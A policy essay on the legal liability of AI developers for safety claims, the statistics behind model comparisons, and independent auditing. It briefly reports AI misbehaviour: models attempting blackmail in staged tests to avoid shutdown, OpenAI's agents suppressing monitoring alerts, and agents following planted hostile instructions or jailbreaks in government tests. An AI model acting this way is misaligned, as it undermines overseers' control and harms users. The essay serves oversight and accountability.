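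SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". An honest developer that never calculated a confidence interval would meet the first condition, but it would also have to argue that leaving the calculation out was reasonable. It could point out that its competitors leave it out too, but that argument gets weaker as bodies such as NIST publish guidance that recommends error bars.

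New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents it required. Under that wording, a developer that had never checked the statistics behind a safety claim could say it didn't know the claim was misleading. Governor Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, which doesn't require the state to prove that a developer knew its statement was false or misleading.

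The federal government has tried to override laws like these. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden them (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to replace them. The order can't override a state statute by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. A federal law that replaced state AI rules might also leave ordinary consumer law in place, and the suits against OpenAI rest mainly on ordinary state law.

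### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers to obtain evidence. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over documents and information about a model. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to give access through an API or "further technical means", including source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

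The Office can fine a developer for refusing access or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. So if a developer tells the Office that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an old one, the Office can ask how many prompts each model failed, rerun the comparison, and fine the developer if its answer was misleading.

The AI Office has weaker powers over what the developer tells the public. The AI Act has no general ban on misleading advertisements for models. Separate EU consumer law bans them, but national authorities enforce that law. The AI Office also has to protect trade secrets, so it could find a comparison worthless without customers ever learning the details.

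### Safety statements to investors

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave far more people a legal interest in whether its statements are accurate. The ban on defrauding investors also applies to private companies that sell shares, but now anyone who buys Anthropic's stock can potentially sue. The company has also published a registration statement, which describes the business to buyers in a public offering.

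If a registration statement is misleading about an important fact, the company is generally liable to those who bought the shares it covers, even if the mistake was innocent. For other statements, such as a launch announcement, investors have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement (which courts usually presume for a widely traded stock), and that it caused their loss. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

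In cases about exaggerated AI claims, the SEC has so far mostly asked whether the technology did what the company said. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that needed human help with most orders. None of these cases concerned safety or a comparison between models.

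In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If a developer told investors that its model was "likely" the best-aligned in the industry, they would probably assume that the developer had tested the model on sale. The statement could therefore mislead them if the developer had tested only a preview version and didn't say so.

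A company also can't always justify withholding a bad result by saying it wasn't statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors said that a drug company had hidden reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. The company replied that there were too few reports to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance a general requirement, because doctors, regulators and investors act on weaker evidence when the harm is serious.

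Warning investors about a risk doesn't fully protect a company either. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's amended registration statement of 10 November, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Such a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told. But in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because the company had described a security failure as something that could happen when it allegedly knew that one already had.

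### True numbers, weak evidence

In the earlier example of 30 harmful answers against 40, the developer could advertise "25% fewer harmful answers in our tests". That claim would be literally true, even though the paired interval includes zero.

A regulator that had to prove the advertisement false would probably lose, because the best estimate from the data is that the new model is better. A regulator that only had to show inadequate support would have a good chance of winning, provided that readers take the sentence as a claim about future requests. California treats private plaintiffs and public officials differently. In *King Bio* (2003), an appeals court held that private plaintiffs have to prove an advertisement false or misleading and can't demand the evidence behind it. A section of the state's advertising law lets state and local officials ask a company for the facts behind a claim,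 and it specifically mentions claims that compare a product's safety with that of other products. If the reply is inadequate, officials can tell the public why the claim is misleading or seek a court order to stop or change it.

The claim "we found no significant increase in help with biological weapons" is more worrying. It would also be true if each model answered 50 such requests without a failure, but a model that helped with one request in 20 would have an 8% chance of answering all 50 safely. A reader who took the claim as evidence of safety would be badly misled. SB 53 would apply because the claim concerns catastrophic risk, and the dispute would be over whether the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. It would be hard to defend if the developer knew that the test was too small to detect an increase that mattered.

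Prosecutors have won a criminal conviction over a claim whose numbers were accurate. In 2002 the drug company InterMune announced that a trial of its lung drug showed a survival benefit, with 70% fewer deaths among patients with mild to moderate disease. The trial had missed its primary endpoint, and the company chose that group after seeing the results. Prosecutors disputed the conclusion but not the figures. A jury convicted the chief executive, Scott Harkonen, of wire fraud, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2013. A later trial of the drug in 826 patients stopped early because it showed no benefit. President Trump pardoned Harkonen in 2021.

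The conviction shows that a misleading conclusion can be unlawful even when the figures behind it are true. It also shows that prosecutors face a high bar, since the jury had to find that Harkonen intended to defraud. Most weak safety claims probably come from optimism and ordinary statistical mistakes, so the remedy for them should be cheap and quick, and shouldn't require proof of a state of mind.

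### Which remedy fits?

The least burdensome remedy is to require developers to keep their evidence on file. The SEC already forbids investment advisers to advertise a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it on demand. For an AI comparison, the file would hold the exact model versions, the judge's instructions, the analysis plan and the four paired counts. SB 53 imposes a narrow duty of this kind by requiring a developer that removes information from its published safety documents to keep the full version for five years. However, the public learns nothing from the file until an official asks to see it.

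A disclosure rule could require anyone who publishes a safety comparison to report the number of failures, the number of independent prompts and the uncertainty interval for the difference alongside it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but it doesn't specify any statistics, so describing the model as "comparable to the previous model" might be enough. Many customers would ignore an interval, but rivals, journalists and large buyers could use it to challenge the claim without waiting for a regulator.

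Such a rule would also have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require advertisers to add purely factual, uncontroversial information if this isn't unduly burdensome. Sample sizes fit that description. Laws that require companies to publish judgements are harder to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

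Corrective statements deal with a false belief that already exists. In 1977 an appeals court upheld an order requiring Listerine's maker to state in its next $10 million of advertising that the mouthwash wouldn't prevent colds. This doesn't work as well for AI, because a developer may have replaced the model before the case ends. A correction is still useful if it goes directly to the businesses that chose the model because of the claim.

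Approving safety claims in advance gives the strongest assurance, but a review as long as the FDA's for nicotine pouches would be far too slow for AI. Requiring approval also raises constitutional problems in the US. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), an appeals court held that the FDA couldn't reject health claims for dietary supplements without considering whether a disclaimer would prevent deception. Approval makes more sense when a claim gives the developer a legal benefit, as the EU's "similarly safe or safer" status does. The AI Office could reasonably check the comparison before the developer relies on it to skip an outside evaluation.

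For ordinary public claims, the best combination seems to be requiring developers to disclose their numbers and keep the supporting file. Outsiders could then check whether the numbers support the claim, and officials could inspect the file to confirm that the numbers are real.

### Would developers publish less?

The main objection to this is that developers publish most of their safety results voluntarily, and the threat of lawsuits could make them stop.

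California's lawsuit gives the objection some support. Boone reports that the attorney general cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The case against OpenAI might have been weaker if it had published neither. The nonprofits similarly cite executives' warnings in their suit.

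Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies tended to provide less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

But a developer's admission that its model is hard to control helps a plaintiff who says the model is dangerous and hurts one who says the company hid the problem. A rule against unsupported comparisons penalises a developer for claiming more than its data support, so the developer can avoid the penalty by publishing the data with a modest claim. Large developers can't stay completely silent either, because SB 53 and the EU's rules require them to disclose some results to the public or to regulators.

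A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions, could reduce the remaining risk. Congress passed one in 1998, when businesses were afraid to discuss whether their computers would keep working in the year 2000. Under that law, a company was generally liable for an inaccurate statement about its readiness only if a plaintiff showed by clear and convincing evidence that the company knew the statement was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless. Plaintiffs also generally couldn't use a company's formal readiness disclosures against it to prove that the contents were true.

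For AI, a safe harbour could protect a comparison from penalties for deception if the developer had:

- registered the endpoint, margin and analysis before testing
- published the counts, the interval and any departures from the plan
- reported every comparison it ran for the claim, including unfavourable ones
- kept its announcement within what the interval supports.

The last condition would stop a company from putting "safest model" in a headline while disclosing the uncertainty only deep in the report. The protection shouldn't extend to legal claims that a product injured someone, since a well-reported test doesn't compensate a victim. It also shouldn't copy the 1998 law's limits on evidence, because courts may need a developer's own reports to establish what the developer knew about a danger.

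Developers would still choose what to test, so a company could qualify for the safe harbour by comparing its models only where it expected to win. Readers of the published file couldn't tell whether the company had left out an unfavourable comparison. To rely on the safe harbour, a developer would therefore have to let someone outside the company check its records of the tests it actually ran.

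## What could independent auditors check?

Two developers could publish the same pair of violation rates, one after an honest test and the other after discarding nine worse runs. Readers couldn't tell from the published numbers which developer had discarded runs, but someone with access to the companies' records might. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify leading developers' safety and security claims. Most outside evaluators get only the same access as ordinary users.

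### Auditing one claim

The earlier advertisement's claim of "25% fewer harmful answers in our tests" was based on 30 harmful answers from the new model and 40 from the old one.

The auditor would begin with the registered plan. They would check its hash, compare its date with the time of the first recorded test, and list every departure from the plan.

The developer may have tested a different model from the one it sells. To check, an auditor can send the same few hundred prompts to both and see whether their answers differ by more than chance would explain. The auditor should also check the system prompts and filters, because the developer can change them without changing the model.

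Auditors could rerun the test with only 4,000 answers, but the counts won't match exactly because the models answer partly at random. If the new model failed 30 times in the first run, chance alone could produce anywhere from about 15 to 45 failures in the second. A rerun can therefore reveal a large error, but it can't show whether a difference of ten failures is due to chance.

A rerun also can't show whether the developer trained the new model on the test prompts. To check that, the auditor has to write new prompts. Suppose the old model fails on about 2% of each set, while the new model fails on 1.5% of the developer's prompts and 6% of the auditor's. On 500 new prompts, that would be 30 failures instead of the seven or eight expected at 1.5%. Chance can't explain such a gap, and harder prompts probably can't either, since the old model did no worse on them.

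An auditor can check the stored results by comparing a random sample of grades with the original answers. If someone had altered 20 of the 2,000 grades for one model, a random sample of 300 would have a 96% chance of including at least one altered grade.

Human raters then test the judge, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Their overall agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 40 of 2,000 answers and agree on 98% of the answers. They would have flagged the same answer only 20 times and disagreed about 40 others. Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance, would be

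(0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

where 1 is perfect agreement. With only ten failures separating the two models, the auditor would have to resolve those disagreements before relying on the raters.

Unreported runs are the hardest to find. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power, but mainly to reveal large undisclosed projects. A test of 4,000 answers uses far too little computing power to be noticed this way. The logs of the testing software and the judge are more useful, because every graded run leaves a record there. An employee could still run the test from a private account, so the auditor can report only that the logs and interviews revealed no other runs.

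Finally, the auditor should compare the advertised claim with the result. The confidence interval for the paired difference includes zero, so the auditor should refuse to endorse the claim of 25% fewer harmful answers and suggest wording such as "30 harmful answers against 40 in 2,000 requests, a difference that could be due to chance".

### What an auditor's opinion would say

Financial auditors distinguish two levels of confidence. In a limited assurance engagement, such as a review of a company's quarterly accounts, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't fit. They then report only that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the accounts are materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level of a full annual audit, is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. It takes much more testing and supports a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly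 stated in all material respects.

For a model comparison, the two opinions might read:

- **Limited:** "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer departed materially from its registered plan when comparing versions A and B."
- **Reasonable:** "In our opinion, the developer's report that version B gave fewer harmful answers than version A on the registered test is fairly stated in all material respects."

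Neither opinion means that version B is safe, or even safer in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues warn that financial auditing has long had an "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. An AI auditor would face the same misunderstanding whenever a company shortened the opinion to "independently audited".

An error is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the report. In the running example, a single wrong grade is material because it can decide whether the difference is significant. An auditor who checked only a sample of the grades couldn't give reasonable assurance that the result was significant. A clearer result from a larger test would stay significant despite a few wrong grades, so it would be cheaper to audit.

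### AVERI's four levels

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The proposal that accompanied the launch defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), and its cost figures are loose estimates (Fortune, 2026).

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | Would it catch selective reporting? |
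|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information | Not reliably, because the auditor takes most company statements at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, safety documents, decision records, staff | Yes, in the areas the auditor samples |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff | Yes, along with most concealment |
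| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Yes, even if the company actively tries to deceive |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As of January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. AAL-1 is too weak for a comparative safety claim, because a company could pass it after running ten comparisons and publishing only one.

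These levels are for audits of whole companies. The proposal argues that an auditor can be right about a company's best-behaved product and still mislead people about the company, which may use a riskier model internally. That's a good reason not to treat an audited comparison as a verdict on a developer. An audit of one comparison needs far fewer interviews and documents, so it could probably reach the rigour of AAL-2 for much less than $1 million.

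Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), is more reserved. It accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, but describes them as a complement to internal processes, for use "where appropriate".

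### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Rivals have the skill to run such tests well and a strong incentive to look for faults.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were the best at obeying a system prompt when a user tried to talk them out of it, but were weaker than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused fewer but gave more false answers.

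Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, giving an automated investigator 50 attempts of about 100 turns at each model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of the results, reports that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse, including bioweapons. Every model tested attempted blackmail in some of the staged scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

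Some of the most credible findings didn't favour the tester. Anthropic ranked a competitor's model above its own flagship, and OpenAI reported that Claude did best on one of its tests. But OpenAI pointed out that this test used attacks developed against its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models for scoring and used a text format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and neither company's results would justify advertising one model as safer than another.

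The exercise also shows why auditors should check the grader. OpenAI's main jailbreak test asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations, and an automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from grader errors, which an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have missed. In one case, a landlord wanted to disguise discrimination against tenants. The grader failed Opus 4, which had responded with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and passed Sonnet 4, which had refused bluntly.

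### Government tests of Chinese and American models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, publishes the most detailed official comparisons of models from different companies. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes its first large comparison, from September 2025, which tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in their tasks.

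Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap between 94% and 8%, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew broader conclusions than the tests support. In the announcement, he said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, although the tests compared only seven models and not the two countries' industries.

Hartford, who makes uncensored models and so has a stake in the argument, called CAISI's report on DeepSeek a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks, and that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. The second objection is wrong as stated, since one of the American models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But NIST's announcement gives one figure for all the American reference models, so readers can't tell how much of the gap reflects the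 difference between open and closed models.

Private benchmarks are still useful, as CAISI's next big comparison showed. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer in capability to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test (90% to 91%), but trailed it on PortBench, a private programming test (44% to 60%).

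CAISI took two precautions that an auditor would look for. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. To combine the benchmarks, it used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, with

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescaled ability so that a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 (±28) and Opus 4.6 scored 999 (±27), so V4's odds of solving a given task were about a third of Opus 4.6's. The size of the gap depends on which tasks count. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, and V4 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics but well behind in hacking and abstract reasoning.

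These scores measure capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also compares safeguards. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested most of the American models with their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without added filters, because that is how each would normally reach users. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model would be safer if all had the same filters.

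The hacking-refusal test has only 30 requests. If one model complied with three and another with nine, the standard 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from almost 0 to 40 percentage points. CAISI also picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, which can exaggerate a model's weakness if it used the same requests to choose the jailbreak and score the model. CAISI avoided this problem in its agent-hijacking test by choosing the attacks on one set of tasks and measuring them on another.

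The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. Two closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes called the results preliminary and said that the simulated network had no active defenders.

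Even official scores for the same model can differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint report later that month. The first score had a standard error of 0.9 points, so the gap is nearly three standard errors, and the settings probably differed. When CAISI expanded its questions about Chinese political censorship to test an earlier Kimi model, it warned that the new scores weren't comparable with its old ones. An audited comparison needs similar warnings.

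CAISI is also not a neutral party. It says its duties include representing US interests abroad and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's figures show a widening gap between the US and China, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. Both could be accurate, since they average different tests. China has its own official tester, the research academy CAICT. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated 15 Chinese models for risk in July 2025 but published most of its results without naming the models, so buyers can't use those results to choose a model.

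### METR's access and its right to publish

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI systems, has had the deepest documented access to developers' evidence. Its reviews examine whether a developer's argument about risk is sound, and Brundage and colleagues count one of them among the first AAL-1 audits.

In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) found that the company's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) read the unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. For a later report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one and explained the differences, so readers can see whether a conclusion softened after the company responded.

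Between February and March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents might act against the companies that use them internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

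An auditor comparing models could keep the test prompts secret and still tell the public whether the results support the safety claim. Since October 2026, METR has had access inside Anthropic, with a right to publish and limits on what the company may redact. Those terms matter more than the amount of access, because a developer that could stop publication could invite five auditors and release only the most favourable report.

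### Who pays, and who opens the door?

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to another after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about depending on a few large clients. Financial rules often treat receiving 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees from one client as a threat to independence. An AI auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher at first.

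Rotation is a common way to keep financial auditors independent of their clients. The EU generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, and the US requires a new lead partner on an audit after five. An audit firm has less reason to please a client it will lose anyway. But frequent rotation would be difficult in AI, where few teams can do the work and each new one has to learn the developer's systems.

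A more direct solution is pooled funding, in which developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee. Good evidence for this comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories' auditors assigned at random, paid from a central pool and rechecked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pooled payment contributed.

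Auditors depend on the developer for access as well as money, and both are sources of pressure. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after their joint exercise, in a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic said at the time that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Even so, a company shouldn't be able to decide alone whether a critical tester may continue. The problem is worse when an audit compares the developer's model with a rival's, because the rival never agreed to the audit and its terms of use may forbid sending thousands of harmful requests.

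Legal protection would help independent auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. A developer could promise not to sue them or close their accounts, and a law could require the same of every developer. The protection should also cover testers hired by a competitor, if they report the results to both companies and don't use the answers to train a model.

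Finding enough auditors may take longer than fixing the rules. The work requires people who understand statistics, model testing and security, and many of them have worked for a leading developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but allow other specialists to contribute if they disclose their shares. The EU's requirement for outside evaluation of the most advanced models will increase demand for the same people. One practical response is to audit only the comparisons that developers advertise and let specialists in statistics or biology work under a lead auditor.

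A public register could make auditor-shopping visible. Each engagement would go on the register when it began, with the claim, the auditor, who was paying and any shared financial interests. If a developer ended three engagements and published the results of a fourth, readers could ask why the first three ended. When auditors disagreed, readers could also use the register to check whether they had tested the same versions with the same filters.

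### Should companies advertise an auditor's results?

Auditors should allow their results to be used in marketing, but only under a licence, because buyers won't benefit much from an audit they never hear about. Stiftung Warentest, a German foundation that tests consumer products, requires a licence from companies that want to advertise its grades.

The main danger is charging a separate fee for the licence to advertise results. Only companies with good results want to advertise them, so the auditor would earn more when it reached favourable conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor should include the licence in its fixed fee or grant it for free.

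The licence could require the developer to use the exact wording the auditor approved, name both model versions and link to the full opinion. It should expire if the developer changes the model or the safeguards in a way that could affect the comparison. If the developer wrote "independently proven safest" above an opinion that covered 2,000 requests, the auditor could withdraw the licence and publish its reason the same day, long before a regulator could act.
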